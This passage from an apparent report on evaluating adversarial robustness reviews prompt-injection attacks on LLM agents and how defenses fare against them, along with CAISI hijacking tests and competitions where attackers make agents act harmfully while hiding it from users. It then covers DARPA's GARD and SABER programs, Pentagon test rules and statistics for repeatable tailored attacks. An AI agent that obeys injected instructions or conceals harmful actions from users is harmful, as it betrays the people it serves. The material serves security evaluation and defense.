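Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted data, and PromptGuard is another filter. Across these six defenses, the average rises from 13% to 91% in one study and from 20% to 40% in the other.

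Without a defense, Qwen3-4B fell to the best adaptive attack in only 57.5% of cases, so there is no reason to expect the attack to reach 90% when the model is protected. Compared with this baseline, PromptGuard gave no protection and PIGuard very little.

Limited ability to carry out the injected tasks can't explain much of the small models' resistance here, because He and colleagues ran the adaptive attacks only on cases in which at least one simple fixed attack had already succeeded against the unprotected model. Adaptive attacks are resource-intensive, so they used 40 such cases instead of the 420 they used for the fixed attacks. Qwen3-4B was therefore able to carry out the injected task in all 40 cases, yet the best adaptive attack failed in 17 of them. On Llama-3.1-8B, it failed in 26.

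The more likely explanation is that the adaptive attacks were weak. Against the unprotected Qwen3-4B, three of the six adaptive attacks had lower success rates than the weakest of the five fixed attacks, even though they ran on easier cases. Two of these three were limited to 80 queries per case.

The highest success rates for adaptive attacks on Qwen3-4B all came from a search modelled on the one by Nasr and colleagues, with a limit of 200 queries instead of 800. The lower limit probably explains only part of the difference in results between the two studies, since the original search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries. The quality of the model that writes the attacks may matter more. Nasr and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro with its largest reasoning budget. Four of the other five attacks in the later study used models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, which may be why they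 did worse than the search.

The case selection, by contrast, may account for part of the rise from 21.7% to 41.8%, because the 40 cases were easier than the 420. With 40 cases, the sampling error for a single defense is about eight points. The 20-point gap is therefore rough, and it reflects these particular attacks more than the robustness of the defenses.

Fixed prompts gave a misleading ranking of the two defenses. PIGuard did far better than Prompt Sandwiching under the fixed attacks (5.7% against 25.5%) but far worse under the adaptive ones (50.0% against 27.5%).

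He and colleagues also propose a defense, RETA, which trains the agent to check each action against the user's task. No adaptive attack succeeded against it in more than 7.5% of cases on either model. Other defenses did much worse under the same attacks, but the attacks also failed in many cases on unprotected models. Meta SecAlign had an attack success rate of 25.0% in this study, while a larger version had a rate of 96% under the stronger search. RETA hasn't been tested against the original form of that search, so its low rate is promising but not yet strong evidence of robustness.

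### Government tests of agent hijacking

The US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), ran a similar experiment in January 2025, described in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. The institute tested agents that used the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resisted AgentDojo's existing attacks much better than its predecessor.

The staff worked with the UK AI Security Institute to develop new attacks using a random subset of user tasks from AgentDojo's simulated workplace, then tested them on the remaining tasks. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three environments, which the team had not used to develop them.

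Testing on held-out tasks makes this result more convincing. An attacker who revises a prompt hundreds of times for one task may find wording that works only there. Here the wording was fixed before the final test, so the 81% measures a weakness of the model across tasks. Although the attack was tailored to the model, anyone who has the text can replay it.

CAISI also fixed bugs in AgentDojo and added injection tasks with more serious consequences: running a malicious program, sending out a user's files in bulk and sending personalized phishing emails. It recommends reporting results for each task separately, because an average gives a harmless email the same weight as a mass theft of data.

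Repeated attempts also raised the average success rate over five injection tasks, from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of 25 would almost always succeed. The much smaller rise means the agent resisted some attacks consistently and failed on others most of the time. A test report should therefore state the number of attempts, as with the randomized image defenses in section 4.

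CAISI later worked with the UK institute, several AI companies and Gray Swan, which runs attack competitions. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports on more than 250,000 attempts by over 400 participants against 13 leading models. Participants found at least one successful attack on every model. According to the competition paper, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), the organizers shared the full data with both institutes. Participants had to make the agent do something harmful and hide this from the user, who often sees only the agent's final answer.

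The models differed sharply in how many attacks succeeded, and more capable models were not always more robust. Attacks that worked on the more robust models were also likely to work on the less robust ones, but not the other way around. If a fixed prompt set is built from attacks on less robust models, a more robust model may therefore pass it easily and still be vulnerable to new attacks.

### What competitions measure

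*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier, larger competition that collected 1.8 million attacks on agents that used 22 models. The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* puts the number of participants at nearly 2,000. More than 60,000 of the attacks, or about 3%, succeeded.

That 3% is the share of attempts that succeeded, which is a poor measure of the agents' robustness. A real attacker needs only one success, and Nasr and colleagues note that most submissions in open competitions may come from inexperienced or repetitive participants. The organizers also built a benchmark by selecting attacks from the competition, and *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that replaying these attacks gave success rates near 100% for all the agents tested.

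The competition in *The Attacker Moves Second* shows the same problem for a single defense. In one challenge with Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without a defense and 0.4% with MELON. MELON looks excellent by the share of submissions that succeeded, but participants still broke it in that challenge.

Success rates per submission can make a defense appear to help the attacker. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without PromptGuard and 23.8% with it. The more likely reason is that the two challenges attracted different people or different amounts of effort. Competitions are therefore useful for showing that a defense can fail, but their success rates are a poor basis for comparing defenses.

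### People against automated search

Nasr and colleagues compared human participants with their search on 29 combinations of task, model and defense that both had attacked. The participants together broke all 29, while the search broke 20 (69%) with up to 800 queries for each.

This comparison favors the people, because hundreds of them could try each scenario while the search ran only once. The search's results vary a lot between runs, so several runs would probably have broken more. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75% of them, and the search beat the other two. The evidence shows that many people competing for prizes find attacks that one run of the search misses, but not that a typical expert does better than the search.

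A crowd may have the advantage because its members try different ideas, while automated attackers tend to repeat whatever worked first. *PIPETTE* (He et al.) found that two attackers trained by reinforcement learning both kept rewording a narrow set of strategies. The one with the higher success rate during training, 69% against 33%, was less useful for making a model robust. A model trained on its attacks still failed in 47.5% of cases under the strongest of three unseen attacks, compared with 27.5% for a model trained on the other's attacks.

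People can also form a hypothesis about why an attack failed and test it, as Tramèr and colleagues did with image defenses. Participants in the competition could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it processed their text. They didn't know which defense they faced, if any, so their success didn't depend on having studied its design.

### Why text has no AutoAttack

AutoAttack can rely on gradients because pixel values can change by tiny amounts, whereas words can't, and a small change in wording may alter a model's behavior unpredictably. GCG, the best-known gradient attack on text, uses 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 each) to find a string of just 20 tokens (words or pieces of words), while AutoAttack's Square Attack stops after 5,000. Nasr and colleagues found that gradient attacks on text were still unreliable and used one on only one defense. The agent-written algorithms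 in *Claudini* improve on such attacks but need access to the model's weights.

Text also has no natural counterpart to ε. An image within 8/255 of the original still shows the same object, so the correct label doesn't change. A prompt injection can contain almost any text, so there is far more to search and no obvious point at which to stop.

Success is harder to define too. A program can check whether a classifier gave the wrong label, but deciding whether an answer is harmful takes judgment. Testers often leave that judgment to another language model, which an attack can fool. In one of Nasr and colleagues' experiments, the attacker learned to get a high score by repeating a string many times, which revealed nothing about the defense. The team therefore checked all its successful attacks by hand. AgentDojo can usually check automatically whether the agent carried out the injected task,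 but human judges still had to settle some disputed results.

A search also needs a measure of progress, which a plain record of success or failure doesn't provide, so Nasr and colleagues had a second language model grade each failed attempt from 1 to 10. For the reinforcement-learning attacks, they wrote different scoring rules for different defenses and gave the attacker the part of each paper that explained the defense, whereas AutoAttack is valuable because it avoids such choices.

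Someone could still fix all of these choices and publish the result as a standard suite, which would be a better minimal test than a list of old prompts. But no search for text attacks has a record like AutoAttack's on adversarially trained image models, and the strongest one here failed to break nine scenarios that human attackers broke.

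## How military test programs measure adversarial robustness

Researchers who attack a defense can choose their target, take as long as they need and stop when the defense breaks. A military test team has to report before a decision on whether to buy or field a system. If several companies bid for a contract, the team needs results it can compare across bidders. A second team should be able to repeat the test and get the same answer. The system also has to be tested again after each update, because a retrained network may have new weaknesses.

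A fixed suite meets these needs more easily than a tailored attack. It runs the same way for every bidder and after every update, and testers can estimate the time needed. Nobody can predict how long it will take to find the right attack on an unfamiliar defense, and two teams may find different ones. The US Defense Department has backed both approaches. Its earlier program, GARD, planned to run published attacks against research defenses in a shared testbed. The newer one, SABER, is meant to have a red team (a group that plays the adversary) attack complete military vehicles.

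### GARD's plan for testing defenses

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, invited proposals for GARD in February 2019. It wanted defenses that would withstand whole classes of attack, and a more realistic way to test them. The call for proposals, DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), describes a 48-month program that would test each defense in a series of scenarios. Each scenario would have its own threat model, built from factors like these:

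| Factor | Range in the plan |
|---|---|
| Attacker's knowledge | Everything (white-box), queries only (black-box) or almost nothing ("blind") |
| Point of attack | The training data, the digital input or the physical scene, such as stickers on a street sign |
| Input | Images, audio and video, later from several sensors at once |
| Task | Classification, detection, localization and prediction |
| Resources | Limits on computation and time |

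The plan required at least one scenario in each of its three phases to take place in the physical world. AutoAttack has no physical-world test, since it changes pixel values directly and assumes an attacker can too. The plan was more lenient than research practice about what the attacker knows. It added black-box attacks in the second phase and white-box attacks in the third, whereas researchers assume a white-box attacker from the start.

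Several teams would develop defenses, and another would build the testbed and supply the attacks. A Government Evaluator would devise the scenarios and run the evaluations. DARPA barred any organization from both developing defenses and building the testbed, so that no team would test its own defenses. In most of the research papers discussed so far, the inventors of a defense were the first to attack it.

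However, the evaluations were to "rely exclusively on published attacks", and DARPA ruled developing new attacks out of scope for the participants. The government would set the list of attacks at the outset and revise it before each evaluation. The testbed team would add new attacks as they came out and adapt them to the scenarios, for instance by making a digital attack work in the physical world, which is different from tailoring an attack to a defense. The defenders would also get ample notice of the scenarios, so they could study the attacks before finishing their defenses, whereas a tailored attack is designed after the attacker has studied the finished defense.

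GARD's rule about published attacks may have been less restrictive than it sounds. BPDA and averaging over randomness had both been published by 2018, and Tramèr and colleagues later broke thirteen defenses without inventing any new technique. A GARD evaluator could have done the same, but would have had to write a new loss for many of the defenses. It is unclear from the call for proposals whether such an attack would count as published.

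Neither the call for proposals nor DARPA's later descriptions of GARD's tools mention an attack designed for a particular defense or give any defense's robust accuracy. They show how DARPA meant to test defenses, but not whether evaluators tailored their attacks in practice or what results any tailored attacks produced.

### How GARD scored a defense

DARPA built its two main measures from four accuracies:

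- N: no attack and no defense
- P: under attack, with no defense
- B: under attack, with an existing "baseline" defense
- M: under attack, with the new defense

The Defense Figure of Merit is the share of the lost accuracy that the new defense restores. The Defense Improvement over Baseline Defense compares this gain with the baseline's:

DFOM = (M − P) / (N − P)

DIBD = (M − P) / (B − P)

As an example of a baseline, DARPA named the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues. The targets rose with each phase:

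| Phase | Images, DFOM / DIBD | Sound and video, DFOM / DIBD |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 / 1.3 | 0.3 / 1.3 |
| 2 | 0.7 / 2 | 0.7 / 10 |
| 3 | 0.95 / 3 | 0.95 / 100 |

GARD didn't test the dummy-class defense from section 4, which came later, but the defense's published results illustrate the two measures. With the ordinary CIFAR-10 network from section 1 as the undefended model, N is 94.78% and P is 0%. The baseline is the PGD-trained network without dummy classes, for which B is 46.74%.

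| Attack on the dummy-class defense | M | DFOM | DIBD |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 58.61% | 0.62 | 1.25 |
| DAWA, the tailored attack | 29.52% | 0.31 | 0.63 |

The defense appears 25% better than the baseline under AutoAttack but is clearly worse under the tailored attack. It would have met the first-phase target for DFOM in both cases. DIBD reveals the failure, but only if the tester attacks both defenses equally well. An attack that works on adversarial training but fails on a new design gives a fair value of B and an inflated value of M, so the ratio makes the new design look like an improvement.

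DARPA knew about part of this problem and warned in its call for proposals that people could game a secondary measure, N − M, by pairing a weak attack with a weak defense. An attack that is weak only against the new defense distorts DFOM and DIBD in much the same way. DARPA also wanted testers to show how the scores vary over random samples of inputs, which accounts for luck in the choice of images but not for adversarial examples that the attack missed.

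DIBD also depends heavily on how weak the baseline is. In the CIFAR-10 example, even a perfect defense would score only 94.78/46.74, or about 2.03, so it would miss the final target of 3. A score of 3 is possible only if the baseline restores at most a third of the lost accuracy. For sound and video, the final target of 100 requires a baseline that restores at most 1% of it. DARPA planned to use much larger image datasets than CIFAR-10 and noted how little work existed on audio, so it may have expected weak baselines. But the difference between a DIBD of 100 in one scenario and 2 in another could be due more to the baselines than to the new defenses.

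### From Armory to the Pentagon's own test tools

In December 2021, DARPA (2021) announced the release of several tools from the program. DARPA's *GARD* page credits them to researchers at Two Six Technologies, IBM, MITRE, the University of Chicago and Google Research.

Armory, the GARD testbed, tests a researcher's defense against known attacks in a chosen scenario. Much of the attack code comes from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a Python library that began outside GARD, and MITRE supplied datasets and scenarios. Two laboratories using the same software and settings should be able to repeat each other's tests.

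Teams that use the same testbed may agree on a robustness figure that is much too high, because a fault in the testbed's attack code affects all their results. ART's version of APGD did far worse than another library's in the benchmark of Cinà and colleagues, and ART's PGD code had the "silent success" bug described in section 5. Both findings apply to the versions tested, and later releases may behave differently.

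The APRICOT dataset supports research on adversarial patches, printed patterns that an attacker places in a scene to mislead an object detector. Physical attacks are hard to repeat because light, distance and camera angle change between trials, and a shared dataset removes much of that variation. However, a detector may resist a fixed set of patches made for other detectors and still fail against a patch computed for it.

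Google Research contributed a self-study collection of "test dummies", which are known-broken defenses that represent common ideas. Trainees practise by finding the faults. The collection addresses a part of the job that Armory can't automate. Bruce Draper, then GARD's program manager, said that people trust a system when they know it "has been tested by a skilled evaluator with the right tools and data". The collection may be the same course from which the AutoAdvExBench team took its 24 teaching versions of defenses.

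Armory then moved from research into the Pentagon's test software. JATIC, the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability, is a set of test tools for the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which coordinates AI across the Defense Department. According to Two Six Technologies' *Armory open-source strategy*, the company started the JATIC version in 2023 as a direct copy of GARD's and then changed it radically. The company kept the new version on a closed server at first because the CDAO had not yet decided how JATIC should handle open-source software. It planned to replace the public GARD version with the new one by the end of 2023, under the package name armory-library.

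The old version of Armory had reached 0.18.2, and the new version numbers are based on the date, so 23.12 means December 2023. Two Six promised a release every quarter and expected to make some monthly. Frequent releases help testers keep up with new attacks, but they make results harder to compare. If one bidder's model is tested with the spring release and another's with the autumn release, part of the difference in their scores may come from the software. A test report that names only "Armory", without the version, is therefore incomplete, as is one that names only "AutoAttack".

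### What current US guidance requires

The Pentagon tests systems in several ways. Developmental testing takes place while engineers are still working on the design. Operational testing checks whether the system works for its intended users in realistic conditions, and live fire testing examines how well it survives an attack and how lethal it is. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers operational and live fire testing of systems that use AI. Three passages deal with adversarial attack:

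| Subject | Wording | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Methods for measuring model performance | "robustness against adversarial inputs" | Testing "will" use such methods, and this is one example of what they measure |
| Evaluation of the AI model | "including in the presence of adversarial attacks" | "May" be included |
| Live fire testing | "counter-AI techniques, data poisoning, interrogation, evasion, and extraction" | "Must" be included |

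The manual defines evasion as a deliberate attempt to deceive an AI system, which covers adversarial examples. Its glossary entry for extraction, however, describes the ordinary use of AI to retrieve information from data, while security researchers use the word for stealing a model or its training data. A test team that followed the glossary literally could meet the extraction part of the requirement without attacking anything.

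The manual, as issued in December 2024, does not specify an attack tool, a red team, a perturbation budget or a minimum attack strength, although it refers to other manuals for the general procedures of live fire testing. A team could therefore test for evasion with an attack suite, a tailored attack or images computed on another model. Two programs could both comply and report figures 40 points apart for the same model, as the tests of Mądry and colleagues' network in section 1 show.

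The manual gives attackers much more help with access. Program managers must give testers the training data and the model's technical specifications, and the test organizations are to help write contracts that provide access to the architecture and trained weights. The team that plans the tests must include AI experts. These are the main things a white-box evaluation needs, and outside researchers often lack them.

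The manual also requires an independent test dataset that developers never see. This prevents a developer from fitting the model to the test images, but it does not help testers detect a defense that merely happens to block a known attack. AutoAttack would compute new adversarial examples from the hidden images, and the dummy-class defense would misdirect the attack on those images too.

The rules on updates favor fixed suites. Test strategies must include a plan for spotting changes to the design or environment that may require new tests. Testers must automate as much as possible, including security tests and regression tests, which check that an update hasn't broken something that used to work. According to the manual, training on the same data can produce different models, so the robustness of one version doesn't necessarily carry over to the next.

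The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. It excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until test procedures for them mature, so it does not cover the language-model attacks described in section 7.

It assigns the chief digital and AI officer to issue "guidance, methodologies, and best practices" on testing AI and to coordinate common tools. More detailed advice goes in guidebooks, which explain how to meet the requirements set out in the department's manuals, according to CSIAC (2025), a Defense Department information center. One guidebook is the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025). Another, for autonomous systems, lists adversarial testing among its methods (Department of Defense, 2025).

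The phrase "adversarial testing" also appears in a newer rule, probably with a different meaning. The manual *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), from the Department of War (the Pentagon's new name), took effect in February 2026. According to Jamison (2026), in *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual*, it formalizes adversarial testing and extends cyber tests to updates after deployment. The manual applies to systems across the department, most of which presumably contain no neural network. The phrase here therefore presumably means attacks on software and computer networks, which a program could test extensively without computing any adversarial examples.

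### SABER's operational red team

DARPA proposed SABER in March 2025 because it thought laboratory attacks revealed too little about the risk in the field. In its call for proposals, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), DARPA objects that most researchers give themselves the model's weights and perfect control over its input. On a battlefield, an attacker may have to steal the weights, and a printed patch has to work from many angles, in changing light and despite glare.

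DARPA concludes that earlier research gives "a large upper bound" on how effective attacks would be. As noted above, a measured success rate is a lower bound, but only within a given threat model. If that model gives attackers more than they would have in the field, the rate can exaggerate the danger.

Laboratory results still do not set an upper bound on the danger in the field, because field attackers can do things that a pixel budget rules out. SABER allows its attackers to break into a computer and alter the model's weights, corrupt the data used for retraining, or interfere with sensors electronically. It does not allow them to take over a vehicle's steering directly, because the attack has to go through the AI.

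Contractors develop the attack techniques and combine them in a toolkit, which a government team uses in exercises it plans. Other research teams supply the vehicles. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), the contractors and the government team form the AI red team, which receives no passwords or model weights in advance.

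The plan has two exercises of nine months each. In the first, the red team tries to slow down a self-driving ground vehicle on its way to a destination. In the second, it tries to make helicopter-type drones fail in missions such as reconnaissance. Each exercise includes four week-long experiments:

1. In month 1, the team uses only existing tools and techniques, which gives a baseline.
2. In months 3, 6 and 9, it adds the tools that the contractors have developed.

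This design comes close to measuring what tailoring adds. The baseline resembles a test with known attacks, and the later experiments show how much more the same team achieves with new tools against the same system. But the team will also know the vehicle better by month 9, so the gain won't be due to the tools alone.

#### Scoring the attackers

DARPA measures progress with the AI Red Team Effectiveness metric:

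ARTE = 1 / (θ_P·P + θ_T·T + θ_C·C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without one. T and C are the time and cost of the attack, each scaled between 0 and 1, and the θ values are weights that depend on the setting. The target is an increase of 10% over the baseline by month 3, 20% by month 6 and 40% by month 9.

If all three weights are 1/3, the baseline attack leaves the vehicle with 80% of its normal performance (P = 0.8), and T and C are both 0.6, then ARTE is 1.5. Halving the time and cost raises ARTE by 43%, to 2.14, although the vehicle performs as well under attack as before. Reducing P to 0.2 at the original time and cost also gives 2.14. Someone deciding whether to field the vehicle therefore needs to see P separately, because the same ARTE can result from making a mild attack faster and cheaper or from finding one that removes 80% of the vehicle's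 normal performance.

The weights and the scaling can also differ between the two exercises, so a higher ARTE for the drones wouldn't mean they are easier to attack than the ground vehicle. ARTE has one clear advantage over GARD's metric, because SABER's contractors succeed only if the attacks get better, whereas a weak attack on a new defense could raise that defense's GARD score.

#### Status in 2026

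DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) quotes Nathaniel Bastian, manager of the SABER program, who hopes to create a red-teaming process that the whole department can use. In January 2026, the program's page, *SABER*, still described the operational security risks of battlefield AI as "largely unknown". The following month, Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million SABER contract for BAE Systems.

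The schedule allows four months of preparation before the first exercise. If the program's 24 months began around the time of that award, the first exercise would run from about mid-2026 to early 2027, and the second would end in late 2027. DARPA may have started earlier with other contractors.

### The two-stage cyber test

DARPA contrasts AI security testing with cybersecurity testing, for which the Pentagon has an established process. DOT&E (2014), the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, described the two stages of that process in a memo. In the first, a cooperative vulnerability and penetration assessment, testers work with the program's staff to examine the system and record its weaknesses. In the second, an adversarial assessment, a team that represents a realistic threat attacks the system while its users try to carry out their mission. OPTEVFOR (2025), the Navy's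 operational test force, still includes both stages in its cyber handbook.

The division of labor fits AI fairly well. Testers could run a suite and the checks of section 5 in the cooperative stage, with full access to the model, and leave tailored attacks and battlefield conditions to the red team. The memo also allows the cooperative stage to replace the red team's reconnaissance when necessary, which would help with a weakness in SABER's design. Suppose SABER's red team spends its week trying to steal the weights, fails, and then achieves little with a printed patch. The result suggests the network was hard to break into, but doesn't show how the model would hold up against an enemy who already had the weights. A red team that received the weights from the cooperative stage could test the model directly.

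The comparison is weaker for the results of the first stage. A cooperative cyber assessment produces a list of flaws, such as an unpatched program or a default password, and engineers can often fix each one separately. An attack suite instead produces a robust accuracy figure and a set of altered images. Correcting the model's answers on those images does little to protect it against the many other possible alterations within the perturbation budget. A defense that stops the suite may only have made adversarial examples harder to find, without removing them.

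A threat-representative cyber red team can copy the methods of known adversaries, but DARPA says that no model procedures yet exist for attacking military AI, so an AI red team has to invent much of what it is supposed to represent. If the team limits itself to what an adversary can do today, its result may be the right basis for a decision about next year's deployment, but it supports a narrower claim than robustness under a stated threat model.

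Updates cause the most trouble. For software that changes often, DOT&E has testers use earlier results and known weaknesses to assess the risk of each new version, then propose how much testing it needs. Engineers can often identify which parts of a program an update affects, but retraining can change every weight in a neural network, so a small addition to the training data doesn't guarantee a small change in robustness. Testers can rerun an attack suite after each retraining, and a sharp drop in accuracy would be a useful warning. A steady score is less informative, because a suite that missed the defense's weakness in one version will probably miss it in the next.

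## Making tailored attacks repeatable

A test program that needs tailored attacks as well as a standardized suite still has to defend its results when a losing bidder complains or a new version arrives. Tailored attacks have a poor reputation for repeatability, partly because they depend on who writes them and partly because people use "repeatable" for several different requirements.

### Three meanings of "repeatable"

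A tester may want to get the same score when rerunning the same computation, to let a second team carry out the same procedure, or to compare the scores of two systems.

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society that awards badges to papers with usable software, defines three relevant terms in *Artifact Review and Badging*, though none covers comparisons between systems. "Repeatability" means that researchers can repeat their own computation. "Reproducibility" means that an independent group can get the same result with the original materials, and "replicability" means that it can do so with its own materials. A contract should state which meaning it intends instead of relying on these words, because ACM swapped the definitions of the last two terms in 2020 (*New Changes to Badging Terminology*).

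| Demand | Attack suite | Tailored attack |
|---|---|---|
| Same computation, same score | Yes, with a fixed version and settings | Yes, once someone has saved the finished code |
| A second team can follow the procedure | Yes, with little training | It can follow the same rules but may find a different attack |
| Two systems can be compared | Only if the suite misses about equally much on both | Only if both systems faced similar effort and skill |

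Standardized suites and tailored attacks meet the first demand equally well, because a finished attack of either kind is a program that can be rerun. If the defense is randomized, both give slightly different scores on each run. The suite's advantage is in meeting the second demand.

Different attackers can still end up in nearly the same place. Two teams attacked *Ensemble everything everywhere*, the defense from section 4 that combines predictions from noisy copies of an image, at about the same time. They report their results together in Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*:

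| Attack at 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| First team, based on PGD | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Second team, based on APGD | 13.8% | 15.9% |
| Both teams' attacks combined | 10.9% | 13.6% |

Both teams swapped the defense's unusual method of combining predictions for a plain average, attacked that simpler model, and tried the resulting images on the real defense. Their results differ by about as much as repeated runs of a single attack do. Combining the attacks gained less than half a point, so they must have succeeded on nearly the same images.

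This case covers only one defense and 100 images, and the teams included several of the most experienced attackers in the field. The teams may also have learned from each other before the final version. But the case shows that teams can find different things and still reach the same conclusion.

### Sampling error and search error

Test reports usually give a margin of error, which readers can easily mistake for the uncertainty about robustness. For a measured accuracy p on n images, the usual 95% interval is

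p ± 1.96 · √( p(1 − p) / n )

Suppose a tester had measured the dummy-class defense from section 4 on 1,000 images and found 58.6% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The standard error is 0.0156, so the 95% interval is about ±3 points, or 56% to 62%. DAWA, the attack written for that defense, lowered robust accuracy by 29 points. Testing 10,000 images would have narrowed the interval to about ±1 point, but it would not have reduced the 29-point error from relying on AutoAttack.

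The interval, 56% to 62%, covers sampling error, which comes from the choice of images. It estimates the robust accuracy AutoAttack would measure on all images of this kind. Search error is the gap between that accuracy and the accuracy under the best possible attack, and no formula can estimate it from the suite's own results. Search error can only make a system look more robust than it is, so 62% is a reasonable upper bound on true robust accuracy, but the interval gives no lower bound.

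Better statistics help only with the first kind of error, because they can't account for an attack that nobody ran. In its report AI 800-3 (2026), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) proposed a more refined method that uses statistical models that can account for some test questions being harder than others. NIST applied the method to 22 language models and three benchmarks and found that it often measures uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

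Sampling error does matter when two systems are close, and testers can reduce it by using the same images for both. Say that system A resists an attack on 586 of 1,000 images and system B on 556. With a different set of images for each system, the 95% interval for the 3-point difference is about ±4.3 points, so the order could be due to chance. With the same images, only those on which the systems differ matter. If there are 100 of these, 65 in A's favor and 35 in B's, the interval shrinks to

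1.96 · √( 65 + 35 − (65 − 35)² / 1000 ) / 1000 ≈ 0.02

or ±2 points, and A's lead under this attack is probably real.

### A combined procedure

The procedure below is a synthesis. It joins practices that separate studies recommend, and none of those studies tested the whole sequence.

1. Fix the threat model, the test images and the rule for counting a success.
2. Run an attack suite, and record its exact version and settings.
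3. Apply the warning checks from section 5.
4. Have a team build a tailored attack, with its access, budget, membership and stopping rule fixed beforehand.
5. Save every altered image, and verify the images with a separate program.
6. Archive the attack code with the model and its software, and run it again after every update.

Naming the attack isn't enough for step 2, because APGD performed so differently in two libraries. Cinà and colleagues also found library attacks that crashed under certain conditions or mishandled class labels. Their benchmark, *AttackBench* (2024), wraps each model in code that counts forward and backward passes and sets the same limit for every attack. A test program could use the same counter for both the suite and the tailored attack, so that their computing effort is measured in the same unit.

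Step 3 can show early that the suite's score is unreliable. When Zhang and colleagues applied the planted-example test to the original evaluation of *Ensemble everything everywhere*, the attack succeeded only 60% of the time, against a pass mark of 95%. Running this check at the time would have shown that the 62% was not trustworthy. However, a clean result is a poor reason to skip step 4, because a defense can pass the checks even when the suite overestimates its robustness. If money is short, it makes most sense to skip step 4 for ordinary adversarial training, since tailored attacks have gained so little there.

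#### Terms for the tailored attack

Access to a defense has a large effect on how strong the attack will be. Carlini and colleagues report that in the 2018 study of nine defenses, rebuilding the defenses took five times as long as attacking them. At that ratio, a team with 120 hours would spend 100 on rebuilding and 20 on the attack. Carlini and colleagues ask defenders to release their code, the trained model and a one-line script that runs the complete defense on an input. A buyer can require all three in the contract.

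The budget should cover working hours and passes through the model, with a separate allowance for getting the code to run. Without that allowance, a supplier benefits from delivering code that is hard to use. The team needs people who have broken defenses before and have no ties to the supplier.

The stopping rule should require the team to use the whole budget unless accuracy reaches zero. A team that stops as soon as accuracy falls below the requirement has shown that the system fails it, but the resulting figure can't be used to compare systems. The team should also log the lowest accuracy reached so far at the end of each day. If that figure was still falling on the last day, the budget was too small. If it hadn't changed for weeks, the bound may be tight, or the team may have run out of ideas.

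#### Checking the attack

Tailored attacks need testing too. The attack in the first version of the report on *Ensemble everything everywhere* had a serious error: it ran in several stages, and each stage measured the perturbation budget from the previous stage's output instead of the original image. A pixel value of 120 could therefore rise to 128 in the first stage, 136 in the second and 200 in the tenth. Changes to the images were up to ten times the permitted size.

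Stanislav Fort, one of the defense's inventors, found the bug. This is a good argument for showing the supplier the attack before the result becomes final, since nobody has a stronger reason to look for mistakes in it. For the corrected version, the first team wrote a script that saves the altered images and a standalone one that tests them on the original defense.

### What an archived attack can catch

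The archive should contain the attack's code as well as its images, so that testers can compute new images on a retrained model's weights. In the tests of Mądry and colleagues (section 1), accuracy was 14 to 18 points higher on images computed from a separately trained copy of a network than under PGD run directly on the network. A retrained model tested on old images may show a similar gain even if its design has not changed.

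Rerunning the attack code can show that an old weakness has returned. A supplier might fix a flaw and then reintroduce it months later by merging an old file, or remove a slow component that had helped the defense. These checks take computing time but little skilled labor, so a program can run them after every update.

An archived attack can't reveal a new weakness, and it can also stop working for reasons unrelated to robustness. The code for DAWA must specify which output is the dummy for each class. If an update reordered the outputs, the old code would attack the wrong ones and measured accuracy would rise. Changes to the defense can also require a new attack, as they did with Sabre (section 4).

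A fall in accuracy under an archived attack is therefore easier to interpret than a rise. After a rise, testers can use a planted adversarial example to see whether the attack still works on the new version. The type of update also suggests how much to repeat:

| Update | Reasonable minimum |
|---|---|
| Retraining with the same design | Suite, warning checks and all archived attacks |
| New filter, detector, random component or decision rule | The same, plus a new tailored attack |
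| New threat model | The whole procedure from step 1 |

### Wording the result

"The system is 58.6% robust" leaves out that the figure is an upper bound and who tried to lower it. A better statement, here with invented figures for the effort, would be:

> Against a white-box attacker with a budget of 8/255, version 3.2 classifies at most 29.5% of the 1,000 test images correctly. We obtained this figure with suite S, release 4, and a tailored attack that took two people 120 hours and 10 million passes through the model. A stronger attack could lower it further.

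If a contract requires "at least 50% robust accuracy", an attack can show that a system fails the requirement but not that it meets it. Testers can only verify a requirement such as "no attack within the stated effort brings accuracy below 50%".

The effort specified in such a requirement should reflect the adversaries the buyer expects. NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, argues that testing is worthwhile even without guarantees, because it can close off many attacks and raise the difficulty beyond what would-be attackers can manage. But an adversary may need more or less time than the testers did. One who has to steal the weights first needs more, and one with a better agent for writing attacks needs less. The statement should therefore give a date and name any automated tools the team used.

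### Objections to the procedure

#### The result depends on the team

The obvious way to rely less on one team's attack is to use two teams that work independently until both have finished. The program then counts the model as fooled on an image if either team fooled it. If each team succeeds on many images that the other missed, a third team would probably find more.

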